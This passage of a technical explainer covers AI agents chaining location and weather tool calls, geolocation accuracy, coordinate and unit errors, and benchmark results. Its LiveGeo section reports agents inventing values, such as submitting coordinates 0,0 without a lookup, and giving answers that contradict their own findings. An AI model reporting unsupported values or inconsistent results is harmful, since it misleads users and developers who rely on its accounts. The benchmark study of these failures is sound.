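Results also vary with the set-up. Popescu and colleagues report 19.6% full accuracy for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Kovalenko and Redchych, who converted NESTFUL's references to their own notation, got 0.0% from a Qwen3-4B model before training it. The two papers may have used different releases, but a gap this large suggests that the notation and prompt matter too. Kovalenko and Redchych's models rarely used references on NESTFUL even after training, because the references in the training examples were only to identifiers and addresses, not to computed numbers.

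A second benchmark, *NESTOOLS* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), scores nested arguments separately and has models fill each one with a placeholder of the form `API_call_{number}`. GPT-4o scored 77.0 out of 100 on parameters in general and 71.3 on nested ones. Qwen2-7B, a much weaker model, scored 42.1 and 19.1.

To create the tasks, Han and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 write the tools as Python functions and the chains as ordinary code, since models' training data contains far more nested code than nested tool calls. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting Claude write programs. Neither benchmark tests this idea directly, because both required models to write placeholders.

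### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a chain of five steps succeeds

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

of the time. The three-call weather chain succeeds 86% of the time, and a chain of 20 steps only 36%. To get five steps right 95% of the time, a model would need to be about 99% reliable at each one.

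This calculation is a useful warning, but real steps are rarely independent. The exact formula multiplies the probability that the first step is right by the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. A model's score on isolated calls may differ from these probabilities, for instance because the context window is fuller by the fifth call.

Errors also tend to cluster in the harder tasks. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and the other half have a 90% chance of success at each step. The average is still 95% per step, but all five steps succeed in (1 + 0.9⁵)/2 ≈ 80% of cases, compared with 77% if every request had a 95% chance at each step.

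NESTFUL shows the same pattern much more strongly. GPT-4o got 38% of individual calls right, including their arguments. If the calls were independent, it would have matched the full sequence in roughly 4% of tasks, given the average lengths of the two groups, but it did so in 28%. Successes and failures clustered within tasks because some tasks were easier than others, and a model that took a different route would fail several calls in the same task.

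If the model notices and corrects 80% of its errors, a 95% success rate per step rises to 99%, and a chain of five steps succeeds 95% of the time. Mistakes that produce an error message, such as an unknown handle or a broken path, are therefore preferable to mistakes like a missing minus sign, which the model is less likely to notice.

Programs and placeholders remove copying errors but can repeat a single mistake many times. If a model copies coordinates for 20 cities and gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get one wrong on average. If it instead writes a loop that reads the wrong field, all 20 will be wrong, though this error is easier to notice.

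## Location and weather data: sources, formats and errors

An agent can copy every value exactly from one call to the next and still report the weather for the wrong place, either because the starting location is wrong or because two tools use different conventions for the same numbers. `get_location` might return a phone's GPS position, which can be accurate to a few metres; an estimate from an IP address, which is sometimes wrong by hundreds of kilometres; or a city saved in a profile.

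### Where "here" comes from

A phone estimates its position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile phone masts. Google's *How Location Accuracy improves location* describes how Android combines these signals with motion sensors, particularly indoors and near large buildings, where satellite signals are poor. An application without access to the device can look up the user's IP address in a database, as `get_location` does in Anthropic's example.

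Typical accuracy figures for devices come from *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, and *Request location permissions*, Google's guide for Android developers. For internet addresses, *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compares four databases against 37,302 observations from known locations in 175 countries.

| Source of the position | Typical accuracy | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
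| Satellites, phone under open sky | within 4.9 m | *GPS Accuracy* |
| Android, precise | usually within about 50 m | Google |
| Android, approximate | an area of about 3 km² | Google |
| Mobile phone mast | up to a few thousand metres | Google (older help page) |
| IP address, fixed network | median error of 3–16 km | Nabi and colleagues |
| IP address, mobile network | median error of 179–207 km | Nabi and colleagues |

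Android's approximate location covers an area of 3 km², equal to a circle with a radius of about 1 km. That is precise enough for a weather report, but an IP lookup on a mobile network usually isn't.

A saved profile has no error radius, and its home city may be out of date. The user's own words are usually the best evidence of location, so "I'm in Lyon this week" should take priority over any lookup. The application still has to convert the city name to coordinates.

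Devices report an accuracy radius with each position, but its meaning varies. W3C's *Geolocation*, the draft standard for websites that request a device's position, defines the radius at 95% confidence, which means that the true position should lie within it 95% of the time. Android uses 68%, according to its documentation, which Logiqx's *Location APIs* quotes. If errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large in every direction, the two radii are related by

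r₉₅ / r₆₈ = √(ln 0.05 / ln 0.32) ≈ 1.62.

An Android radius of 50 m therefore corresponds to about 81 m at the web standard's 95% level. Mandyam, of the chip company Qualcomm, noted in 2015 that browsers might not meet that level, because the standard only recommended it. The difference doesn't matter for weather lookups, but it could matter for an agent that sends a driver to a specific door.

### Why internet addresses mislead

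An IP location database stores one location for a whole range of addresses. *Why IP Geolocation Can't Be Trusted for Mobile Networks* (Nabi) attributes the databases' poor accuracy on mobile networks to operators sharing one public address among many customers spread over a large area. About 70% of the mobile ranges in the study covered more than 100 km. All four databases did about equally badly on mobile networks, so switching database provider would not help much.

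Errors also varied by region, exceeding 100 km in 66–72% of observations in Africa and 53–61% in Asia, but only 9–20% in Europe. Region and network type are hard to separate in this study. Only about 1% of its main set of measuring devices had a mobile tag, so most of the mobile observations must have come from its other source, speed tests at schools, which the researchers added partly to cover poorer countries. The median for a phone in Germany could therefore be much lower than 179 km.

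Geolocation databases nearly always give the right country. Nabi and colleagues found the wrong one in fewer than 1% of observations, and MaxMind, which sells such a database, estimates 99.8% accuracy for countries in *Geolocation accuracy*. That is good enough for choosing a default temperature unit. For US cities, the company estimates 66% accuracy, even when it counts anything within 50 km as correct.

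MaxMind also supplies an accuracy radius, the distance from the given coordinates within which the user is "likely" to be. Its example gives a radius of 100 km around a point in Massachusetts. Nabi and colleagues checked the radius in the company's free database and found that 51% of observations lay outside it. In a tenth of cases, the error was at least ten times the radius. Because of these errors, a small radius is weak evidence that the listed city is right, though a large one is still a good reason to doubt it.

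If MaxMind can't place an IP address in a city, it leaves the city out and returns only the state or country. A `get_location` tool should do the same. If its output schema requires a city, the developer will have to fill the field with a substitute, perhaps the state capital, and the model will have no sign that the value is a substitute.

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another computer, so the lookup finds that computer's location instead of the user's. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that 48 of 221 commercial VPN exits, the servers where traffic joins the open internet, were not even in the country the provider claimed. A satellite position avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the route of the user's traffic.

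An agent can also get a user's location wrong without a VPN. If `get_location` runs on a remote server and looks up the IP address that sent the request, an application running in a data centre will make every user appear to be there. The application has to pass on the user's own IP address or position instead.

### Old positions

A position that was accurate when the device measured it can be wrong by the time an agent uses it. According to Google, if Google Maps can't find a user's current location, it shows the last one they visited. Someone who has just flown from Frankfurt to Lisbon could still get a Frankfurt position with an error radius of only a few metres. The radius measures the error at the time of the fix, so only a timestamp would reveal that the position is out of date.

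Websites can also save time by accepting a stored position. In the W3C draft, a page uses `maximumAge` to set how old that position can be, such as 10 minutes. The draft also recommends that a browser return the same approximate position for a while, for example 15 minutes, so that a site can't combine several estimates to find the exact position. A train at 300 km/h covers 75 km in 15 minutes, but a delay of that length is harmless for most weather questions. If the position is from the previous day, the agent should check it.

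### How applications pass a location

For web search, both OpenAI and Anthropic let the application state the user's location as a setting. In OpenAI's format, a request for a user in Lyon would include this:

```json
{"type": "web_search",
 "user_location": {"type": "approximate", "city": "Lyon",
                   "region": "Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes",
                   "country": "FR", "timezone": "Europe/Paris"}}
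```

Anthropic's search tool accepts the same four details, according to Spring's *Record Class AnthropicWebSearchTool.UserLocation*, the documentation of a Java library that supports the tool. Neither format has a field for the location's source, accuracy or age, so a city the user typed a minute ago looks the same as one from a mobile IP lookup.

If a developer leaves out `user_location`, the model may still receive a location. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a report on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" Without web search, the model replied that it didn't know. With web search on but no location set, it answered that the user was probably in the United States, and quoted an instruction containing that estimate, which the developer had not written. Setting `user_location` to `{"type": "approximate"}`, with no city or country, removed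 the instruction. A forum reply called the default expected behaviour, although another user's test with a Japanese question found no stated location. Developers can ask the same question to check what the model receives in their own application.

Weather data can also come through search, without a separate weather tool. OpenAI's *Web search* explains that the search tool can use live feeds from other companies, and an answer's list of sources labels the weather feed `oai-weather`. This label helps developers distinguish current data from an old web page about the weather.

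Phones and browsers share a location only with the user's permission. On Android, the user can grant approximate access even when an app asks for precise access, and Google advises developers to make sure the app still works in that case. For apps that target Android 17 and need a location only for the current session, Google's store policy requires a button that grants access for that session. The W3C draft also has precise and approximate modes, and gives a weather application as an example where the city is enough. Approximate access is the better default for `get_weather` because it is far more precise than a typical mobile IP lookup but doesn't reveal an address.

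A browser does not report how it found the position. It may use satellites, Wi-Fi, an IP address or the user's own input, and the W3C draft doesn't guarantee that the result is the device's actual location. If `get_location` relies on a browser, the only source it can accurately report is therefore "browser", and the application has to judge the position by its radius and timestamp.

### From a name to a place

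If the user names a place, the next step is to geocode it. A good geocoder returns several candidates for an ambiguous name, each with its region and country. For "Portland", two of them would be:

```json
{"results": [
  {"name": "Portland, Oregon, United States",
   "latitude": 45.52, "longitude": -122.68},
  {"name": "Portland, Maine, United States",
   "latitude": 43.66, "longitude": -70.26}]}
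```

Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, are about 4,100 km apart. A geocoder that ranks by population puts the Oregon city first, but a user in Boston is only about 160 km from the one in Maine and may well mean that one. Distance is a useful hint but doesn't settle the question, since people also ask about places they plan to visit. The agent can ask which city the user means, or choose one and give the state in its answer.

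If a device has supplied coordinates, the agent should pass them directly to the weather service. Converting them to a city name and back can introduce an error. Coordinates from a phone in Maine might be converted to "Portland", which the geocoder could then place in Oregon. Reverse geocoding, which finds a name for a pair of coordinates, is still useful for showing the user which place the agent used.

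Lookups can also fail because of how a place name is spelled. *TOUMAII*, a dataset of right and wrong tool calls (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026), includes a user who needs a forecast for a meeting in Lisbon. The forecast tool returns an error in Portuguese, saying that it can't find the city "Lisbon" and that `get_locations` lists the available cities. The user then asks the assistant to try again with the correct name or the coordinates. Granite-4.1-3B, a small IBM model, sends "Lisbon" again. The reference answer uses the Portuguese name, "Lisboa", which works.

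This one example doesn't show how often models repeat a rejected name. Pötzsch and colleagues also chose small models because they make many errors, and switched off the models' written reasoning. But the tool could have made the mistake less likely by returning "Did you mean Lisboa?" or by accepting both spellings, as a geocoder with alternative names would. Getting a list of all the cities takes another call, and the model then has to recognise the right entry.

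### Coordinates in the wrong order

Latitude measures how far north or south of the equator a point is, and runs from −90 to 90 degrees. Longitude measures how far east or west of the prime meridian it is, and runs from −180 to 180. People usually put latitude first, but GeoJSON, a common format for map data, puts longitude first. A list such as `[48.85, 2.35]` doesn't show which number is the latitude.

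Paris has latitude 48.85 and longitude 2.35. If a program swaps them, the weather service receives the coordinates of a point in the Indian Ocean about 390 km east of Mogadishu, Somalia. Both values are still within their permitted ranges, so a range check accepts the call and the service returns a normal forecast for warm weather at sea.

A swap always produces a valid longitude, because every latitude lies between −90 and 90. It produces a valid latitude whenever the original longitude also lies in that range. A range check therefore catches the error only if

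|longitude| > 90.

| City | Latitude, longitude | Location after a swap | Does a range check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 48.85, 2.35 | Indian Ocean, off Somalia | No |
| Lyon | 45.76, 4.84 | Inland Somalia | No |
| New York | 40.71, −74.01 | Antarctica | No |
| San Francisco | 37.77, −122.42 | None, as latitude can't be −122.42 | Yes |
| Tokyo | 35.68, 139.69 | None, as latitude can't be 139.69 | Yes |

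Swapping latitude and longitude causes an error for San Francisco, because its longitude is out of range as a latitude, but a developer who tests only with Paris may not notice the mistake. The Model Context Protocol treats an out-of-range value as an execution error, so the server returns a message that the model can use to correct the call. Checking for points at sea would catch the swap for Paris but not for Lyon, whose swapped coordinates fall on land. Comparing the country at the coordinates with the country from the geocoder is more reliable. Named fields, `latitude` and `longitude`, also make a swap less likely than a bare pair of numbers.

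A lost minus sign has a similar effect. The user in the Lisbon example also asks for the temperature at "38.7223 degrees N, 9.1393 degrees W". Western longitudes are negative, so the longitude should be −9.1393. Without the sign, the point is in the Mediterranean, about 55 km south of Cagliari, Sardinia, and nearly 1,600 km from Lisbon. The two places have similar climates, so the temperature alone probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

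Coordinates in degrees and minutes can also be misread as decimal degrees. The latitude of Paris is 48°51′, and a degree has 60 minutes, so the decimal value is 48 + 51/60 = 48.85. Writing 48.51 for the latitude, and 2.21 instead of 2.35 for the longitude, moves the point about 39 km away. The weather there will usually be close to that in Paris, so the error does little harm but could go unnoticed for a long time. Two decimal places are enough for a weather lookup, since 0.01° of latitude is only 1.1 km.

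### Temperatures without a unit

In the Model Context Protocol's `get_weather_data` sample, the result gives a temperature of 22.5 without a unit, and only the output schema specifies Celsius. Another weather sample on the same page uses Fahrenheit and includes the unit in the result.

Suppose the model takes 22.5 to be a Fahrenheit value and converts it for a user in France:

(22.5 − 32) × 5/9 ≈ −5.3°C.

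The agent then warns of frost on a mild day. In general, reading x degrees Celsius as Fahrenheit makes the temperature too low by

x − (x − 32) × 5/9 ≈ 0.44x + 17.8 degrees Celsius.

If a model reports a Celsius temperature above freezing as Fahrenheit, the error is more than 17.8°C. Conversely, if a service returns 59°F and the model reports 59°C, the answer is 44°C too high, but it is obviously wrong.

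When a tool returns a temperature without a unit, knowledge of the place sometimes settles which scale it uses. In the conversation about Lisbon, the temperature tool returns only `{"temperature": 27.7}`. Celsius is a safe inference, because 27.7°F is −2.4°C, which is very unlikely in Lisbon. For Chicago in March, 22.5 is possible on either scale. Wind speed without a unit is harder to judge by common sense, because 10 metres per second, 36 kilometres per hour and 22 miles per hour are all the same wind.

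### Which day, and whose clock

Suppose that at 17:00 on 5 December, a user in Los Angeles asks for tomorrow's weather. In Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many servers use, it is already 01:00 on 6 December. A tool that counts days in UTC will return the forecast for 7 December instead of 6 December. The tool should use the local date at the place the user is asking about, which may differ from both the server's date and the user's.

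A time such as `14:00` is therefore incomplete without an offset from UTC, as in `2026-12-05T14:00:00+01:00`. The result should also include the name of the time zone, such as `Europe/Paris`, because the offset changes when summer time begins. The year-month-day order also avoids confusion between days and months. An error message in the Model Context Protocol gives the current date as "08/08/2025", which is clear only because the day and month are the same number, whereas "08/09/2025" could mean 9 August or 8 September.

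Relative arguments can be ambiguous too. The reference call for the meeting in Lisbon contains `"days": 1`, although the meeting is tomorrow. If the tool counts today as day one, the forecast ends before the meeting. A date field would remove the ambiguity.

### Observations, forecasts and grid cells

An observation is a measurement from a weather station, and a forecast is a calculation about a future time. Some services also calculate the "current" weather from a model instead of measuring it. All three can arrive as a temperature and a short description, so each result should include a label for which one it is. An observation should also include the time of the measurement, and a forecast should include both the time it applies to and the time the service issued it, because a newer forecast may have replaced it.

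A correct tool call can return the wrong kind of data. In another example from Pötzsch and colleagues, a user planning a trip to Tokyo next month wants the average high and low temperatures for that week. The reference call, which receives full marks, is `get_weather` with "Tokyo" as the only argument. But the tool has no date field, and detailed forecasts rarely extend a month ahead. If the tool returns today's weather, the agent needs to recognise that this doesn't answer the question and look for climate averages instead.

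Weather models divide the Earth's surface into grid cells and calculate values for each one, so forecasts apply to areas. If the cells are 10 km wide, every position within a cell may get the same forecast, so a location accurate to 5 m may be no more useful than one accurate to 1 km.

Hills and coasts are the main exceptions. Air temperature falls by about 6.5°C per kilometre of height on average. If a village lies at 500 m but the average height of its grid cell is 1,100 m, an uncorrected forecast will be too cold by about

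0.6 × 6.5 = 3.9°C.

A grid cell on the coast may be mostly water, with milder temperatures than the town at its edge. Some services correct for these effects. An agent can allow for them only if the result includes the position and height the service used.

### Results that make errors visible

If tool results contain a few more fields, a model or a program can detect most of the errors above. For a user in Paris who has granted approximate access on their phone, `get_location` could return this (the values are invented):

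```json
{
  "place": "Paris, Île-de-France, France",
  "latitude": 48.85,
  "longitude": 2.35,
  "accuracy_m": 1000,
  "accuracy_confidence": 0.68,
  "source": "device_approximate",
  "located_at": "2026-12-05T14:04:00+01:00",
  "time_zone": "Europe/Paris"
}
```

After receiving the coordinates, `get_weather` could return this:

```json
{
  "resolved_place": "Paris, Île-de-France, France",
  "requested_point": {"latitude": 48.85, "longitude": 2.35},
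  "data_point": {"latitude": 48.82, "longitude": 2.34, "height_m": 77},
  "source": "Paris-Montsouris weather station",
  "kind": "observation",
  "valid_at": "2026-12-05T14:00:00+01:00",
  "temperature": {"value": 8.5, "unit": "celsius"},
  "conditions": "light rain"
}
```

The station is about 3 km from the requested point, which is close enough. A forecast would have `"kind": "forecast"` and an extra `issued_at` field.

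| Field | Error it can expose | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| `source` in `get_location` | VPN, office network or data centre | `ip` |
| `accuracy_m` | Position too rough to identify a city | `200000` |
| `located_at` | Old position | Yesterday's date |
| `resolved_place` | Wrong Portland, swapped coordinates | "Portland, Maine", or no place at all |
| `requested_point` | Lost minus sign | Longitude 9.14 for Lisbon |
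| `data_point` | Distant station, or a grid cell at the wrong height | 1,100 m for a village at 500 m |
| `unit` | Temperature on the wrong scale | `fahrenheit` beside a value the model took for Celsius |
| `kind` | Observation used as a forecast | `observation` for a question about tomorrow |
| `valid_at` | Wrong day or time zone | 7 December instead of 6 December |

The weather service must derive `resolved_place` from the coordinates it used. If it copies the name from the request, a call with swapped coordinates will come back labelled "Paris", and the field will hide the error. The unit in the result must likewise match the number returned, since the service may not have used the unit requested.

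Ordinary code can do several of these checks before the model reads anything. It can compare countries, measure the distance between `requested_point` and `data_point`, and reject a position that is too old. The model is more useful when the evidence is in the conversation, as in the earlier Oslo and Ashburn example.

Some errors will still pass. An IP lookup can return the wrong city with a small accuracy radius, and a VPN can make a distant user look local. The user can catch these errors if the answer includes the place and time, as in "It was 8.5°C with light rain in Paris at 14:00." If the location came from an IP address, the agent should also say that the location is an estimate and invite the user to correct it.

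## How well agents handle tasks about places

To find the temperature at the weather station nearest to a monument in Innsbruck, an agent has to know or find out where the monument is, compare distances and call the right tools. Researchers have tested these three abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Knowing where things are

In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria. They gave the models no tools and requested six decimal places.

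| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, relative to the monument | 214 m north, 39 m east | 316 m north, 2–3 m east |
| Spread, north–south | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Spread, east–west | 32 m | 15 m |
| Overall error | 268 m | 317 m |

The overall error combines the constant offset with the spread (standard deviation) of the answers:

error² = offset² + spread².

For GPT-4o, this gives √(214² + 39² + 153² + 32²) ≈ 268 m. Gemini's answers agreed closely with each other but were about 300 m from the monument, so asking the model several times and trusting a consistent answer would not have caught the error. The sixth decimal place of a latitude corresponds to about 0.1 m, so the answers looked more than 2,000 times as precise as they were.

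An error of 300 m makes no difference to a weather report, but St. Anne's Column is a well-known monument. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, February 2026) tested 14 models on a much wider range of places, also without tools. In one task, models had to name the city at given coordinates. Depending on the model, they got the country right 59–97% of the time, the province 26–73% and the city only 1–23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for cities.

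Models often named a larger city in the right area instead of the correct one. Given the coordinates of Villanueva, Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, which is in the same province. The grading was harsh, since the benchmark has one reference point per city and gives no credit for a neighbouring city, even though its weather might be the same. But models also did badly at a task closer to geocoding. Given a city's name and either its latitude or longitude, they had to supply the other to within 0.1° (about 11 km for a latitude). They succeeded 8.3% of the time on average, and the best model reached 12.4%.

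Models named the right city for 14.7% of coordinates in North America but only 2.6% in South Asia, so a developer who tests only with American cities may not notice how much weaker models are elsewhere.

An agent should therefore call `geocode` even when the model could write plausible coordinates itself. It should look up elevations too. Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini for the elevation of 840 points across Austria, and the errors had a standard deviation of 344 m for GPT-4o and 394 m for Gemini. An error of 350 m would change the temperature in a forecast corrected for elevation by about 2.3°C. The model's knowledge of countries is still useful as a rough check, for instance to catch coordinates that place Lyon in Somalia.

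### Calculating with coordinates

The distance between two points on a sphere follows from their latitudes φ and longitudes λ:

d = 2R arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) ),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and Δ marks the difference between the two points. For Paris and Lyon, the formula gives about 391 km.

The stronger models in GPSBench could do this calculation reliably, but not the longer ones. These are some of the scores out of 100:

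| Task | Highest score | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two points | 99.9 | 99.1 | 68.2 |
| Compass bearing from one point to another | 99.9 | 97.5 | 45.1 |
| Conversion to another coordinate system | 90.8 | 59.0 | 3.8 |
| Point part of the way along a route | 71.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Area of a polygon | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nine of the 14 models scored zero on questions about area. When asked for the area between four places in Australia, GPT-4.1 named a correct method but answered 2,200,000 km², almost six times the true figure of 371,518 km².

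Truong and colleagues switched off or limited the written reasoning of most of the models. These models would probably do better with more reasoning, and newer models probably would too. But a few lines of code give the exact answer every time and need almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave the calculation to the model. Extra training can help with one task but make the model worse at others. After training on the benchmark's own examples, Qwen3-30B improved from 0 to 25.9 on areas but fell from 90.5 to 78.2 on bearings and from 99.7 to 74.5 on sorting cities by continent.

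Models can make simple comparisons once they have the right numbers. Portland, Oregon, at 45.5° latitude, is further north than Toronto, at 43.7°. Many people would guess the opposite because Canada is north of the United States, and models make the same mistake. When Truong and colleagues added coordinates to 22 questions about directions, GPT-4.1 got 14 right instead of 9. The test was small, but it suggests that for the Innsbruck question, a geocoder should supply the coordinates, code should find the nearest station, and the model should explain the result.

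### Looking up places with tools

Tools can supply facts that a model lacks, but the agent still has to find the right ones. The 2025 benchmark MapEval has one version that supplies the relevant map data with each question and another in which the agent must get the data through map tools. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the published results and found that all 11 agents were less accurate when they had to fetch the data, by an average of 16.5 percentage points. This doesn't mean that agents are better off without tools, because real users' questions don't come with the right map data.

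The version with tools also had 20 questions that the available data could not answer. The most cautious agent declined 13 of them (65%), and the least cautious declined one (5%). The agents that answered the most questions correctly were not reliably better at declining the unanswerable ones.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveGeo*, tested newer models on harder tasks. They built a simulated world from real map data for Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, London, New York and Cape Town. It has 1,376 places and 31 types of tool, for searching maps, planning routes, checking the weather, reading local notices and sending messages, among other things. The benchmark contains 1,237 tasks. In 1,088 of them, nothing changes while the agent works. Nine models attempted these tasks, with the following results:

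| Task | Average | Highest score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a place from a street photo and clues | 23.5% | 37.1% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Find a place that meets several conditions | 24.1% | 38.0% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Plan a journey within a time limit | 22.0% | 31.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Choose a meeting place for a group | 30.8% | 43.8% | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Plan a trip of two to five days | 3.4% | 8.7% | Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro |
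| Choose a place that is safe at the time | 12.9% | 19.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Choose a place using local knowledge | 21.5% | 28.2% | Qwen3.8-Max |

No model was best at everything. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall score, 27.8%, but only Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 did worse at planning journeys.

To pass a photo task, an agent had to select the right place with a tool and also name it in its answer to the user. Claude Sonnet 5 selected the right place in 55 of 132 tasks, but named it in only 35 of those. In nine other tasks, it gave the right name without having selected the right place. Gemini 3.7 Flash selected the right place in 45.5% of tasks, gave the right name in 40.9% and did both in 37.1%. A developer would have to check both the tool calls and the final answers to catch all of these failures.

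In one photo task, Claude Opus 5 had to identify a hotel near another hotel in London. It found the right one, the St. Pancras London, and opened its details, but then selected St Pancras station because the station was "the most prominent landmark in the image". Models made similar errors in the tests without tools. GPT-4.1 chose larger cities over the correct small one, and Abbasi and colleagues suspect that famous buildings north of St. Anne's Column drew the models' answers towards them. If so, having a map tool doesn't remove a model's tendency to choose well-known places.

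The agents also made up values that a tool could have supplied. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly chose Cabo Beach, a restaurant in Cape Town, for a group meeting, but submitted the restaurant's latitude and longitude as 0 and 0 without looking them up. That point is in the Atlantic, about 4,200 km from Cape Town, but it would pass a check that coordinates are within the valid range. Zhou and colleagues used two AI models to assign each failure a main cause, and human reviewers checked the results. Unsupported or false claims were the most common cause, at 37.3%.

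### When conditions change

A place that suits the user at noon may be closed by evening, so Zhou and colleagues gave 149 of the tasks a second version to measure how well agents adapt to changes. Both versions start with the same request and conditions, but in the second, a simulated clock moves forward and events happen on a fixed schedule, such as a road accident or a change to the user's budget. The agent submits a first plan and chooses when to check again. It then has to query the tools to learn what has changed before it gives its final answer.

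In one case, Claude Opus 5 was arranging a dinner for eight. At 11:14 it checked a restaurant called The Buttery, which met the group's requirements. The model then moved the clock to 12:30 and submitted the restaurant without checking it again, although The Buttery had announced at 11:22 that it was closed for a private function.

The average success rate was 19.1% in the static world. It was 5.7% when only events that mattered to the task occurred, and 4.0% when unrelated events occurred as well. The first of these is a relative fall of

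(19.1 − 5.7) / 19.1 ≈ 70%.

Zhou and colleagues report the two falls as relative drops of 70.3% and 79.3%, or 13.4 and 15.1 percentage points. Models with similar scores in the static world could differ widely in the changing one. With only relevant events, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 22.8% to 2.7%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 26.2% to 14.1%.

Most of the difficulty was in noticing the changes. The agents made 72–95% of their queries in the first third of the available time, and only 14.1% of runs found every relevant event. For three of the models, Zhou and colleagues also put each update directly into the model's input. Those models averaged 21.9% in the static world, 16.3% when they were given the updates, and 7.2% when they had to look for them.

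An agent may find an update but not act on it. Among runs that found every relevant event, only 43.1% ended with the right decision. In a journey task with a limit of 56 minutes, Claude Opus 5 found a notice of a 12-minute delay, calculated a new total of 62 minutes and wrote that the trip was no longer possible. In the same answer, it left the field `feasible` set to true. Code that compared the new total with the limit would have avoided the contradiction.

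The falls of 70.3% and 79.3% overstate the effect of the changes, because the grading also changed. In the changing world, an agent failed a task unless it repeated every relevant notice in full, word for word. Most of the static tasks had no such rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the right final decision in 17.4% of tasks, but its official success rate was 14.1%. If only the decisions were graded, its relative fall would be about 34% instead of 46%.

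The test also made some changes harder to notice than they would be in an ordinary chat application, which would pass a new message from the user straight to the model. Of the 309 scheduled events, 188 were changes to what the user or another participant wanted, and an agent had to open a messaging tool to find them.

In a weather agent, the application should be responsible for updating forecasts, so that updates don't depend on the model making another call. If a user plans a picnic from a morning forecast, the application can call `get_weather` again an hour before the picnic and send the model the new result.

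### Longer map analyses

Professional map work needs longer chains of calls. A geographic information system (GIS) is software for storing and analysing map data. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 349 problems from an online forum for GIS users, adapted to new data so that a model could not simply recall a published answer. One task is to extend the boundary of each New York census tract by 400 m and calculate what percentage of the enlarged area is parkland. The agent has 128 tools, and the reference solutions need 11.7 calls on average. A program compares the agent's output file with the correct one.

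The researchers ran six models in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks, 32.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B the fewest, 12.3%. Many of the failed attempts nearly succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.663 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit.

Only 2.9–12.0% of the calls returned an error, depending on the model, so malformed calls can't explain most of the failures. Pothuri and colleagues labelled 1,381 failed runs, some with more than one cause:

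| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A necessary step was missing | 28.3% |
| Steps were in the wrong order | 18.4% |
| The agent used the wrong tool | 13.4% |
| The agent never produced the output file | 9.9% |
| An argument or formula was wrong | 7.8% |

In a typical ordering mistake, the agent calculated the slope of the land before changing the resolution of the height data. Both calls work, but the result is wrong.

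Pothuri and colleagues conclude that agents mainly need to plan better, but results from DORA suggest that better planning would not be enough. This benchmark tests agents on mapping disasters from satellite images and other data. Angelidis and colleagues report that giving three agents the correct order of tools made their tool sequences match the reference 25.6 to 28.9 percentage points more often, but improved their final answers by only 1.1 to 4.4 points. A common error was to pass a tool the wrong earlier output as an argument.

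The two findings are easier to reconcile if GISAgentBench undercounts wrong arguments. In 14.1% of its failed runs, the agent took every necessary step in a valid order but still produced the wrong output, and the names of the tools it called did not explain the error. A wrong distance or input file could cause such a failure, so developers have reason to check the values that pass between calls as well as the order of the calls.

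### Grading, scaffolds and newer models

Strict grading accounts for some of the low scores. In LiveGeo's journey tasks, both Gemini models were right 97.1% of the time about whether a trip was possible, but they met most of the route requirements in only about 19–21% of tasks. For a user who only wanted to know whether they could arrive on time, the models would have been much more useful than the overall score suggests.

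Some reference answers are also questionable. In one LiveGeo task, a user in Tokyo needed a restaurant with gluten-free food. Claude Opus 5 recommended a hotel without confirming that it served gluten-free food, and failed the task. The accepted answer was a different hotel, but the tool's details for that hotel did not mention gluten-free food either. In GISAgentBench, 13.8% of failed runs were on tasks that every model failed in the same way, which Pothuri and colleagues take as a sign of a problem with the task.

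The scaffold, meaning the program and instructions around the model, can matter as much as the model. On MapEval's answerable questions, GPT-4o-mini scored from about 24.9% to 45.2% across five combinations of scaffold and tools. LiveGeo used a simple version of the ReAct loop, in which a model wrote each call as JSON in ordinary text and could make only one call per turn. Some of the weaker models, including Kimi K3, often had their runs cut short for breaking this format, so their scores partly reflect how well they suited the scaffold. GISAgentBench also used a ReAct loop, but cut tool results to 4,000 characters, stopped agents after 50 calls and ran each task only once per model.

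An application built for a single purpose could avoid several of these limits. It could let the model make calls in parallel, have code copy coordinates from one result into the next call, and check the final answer against the selected place before the user reads it. None of the papers measured how much these changes would help on LiveGeo or GISAgentBench.

The models tested are recent but no longer the newest. LiveGeo tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while GISAgentBench tested slightly older ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of these papers has scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GISAgentBench used Claude Fable 5 only to write the reference solutions, which three GIS experts then checked.

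## When a tool returns an error or an unusable value

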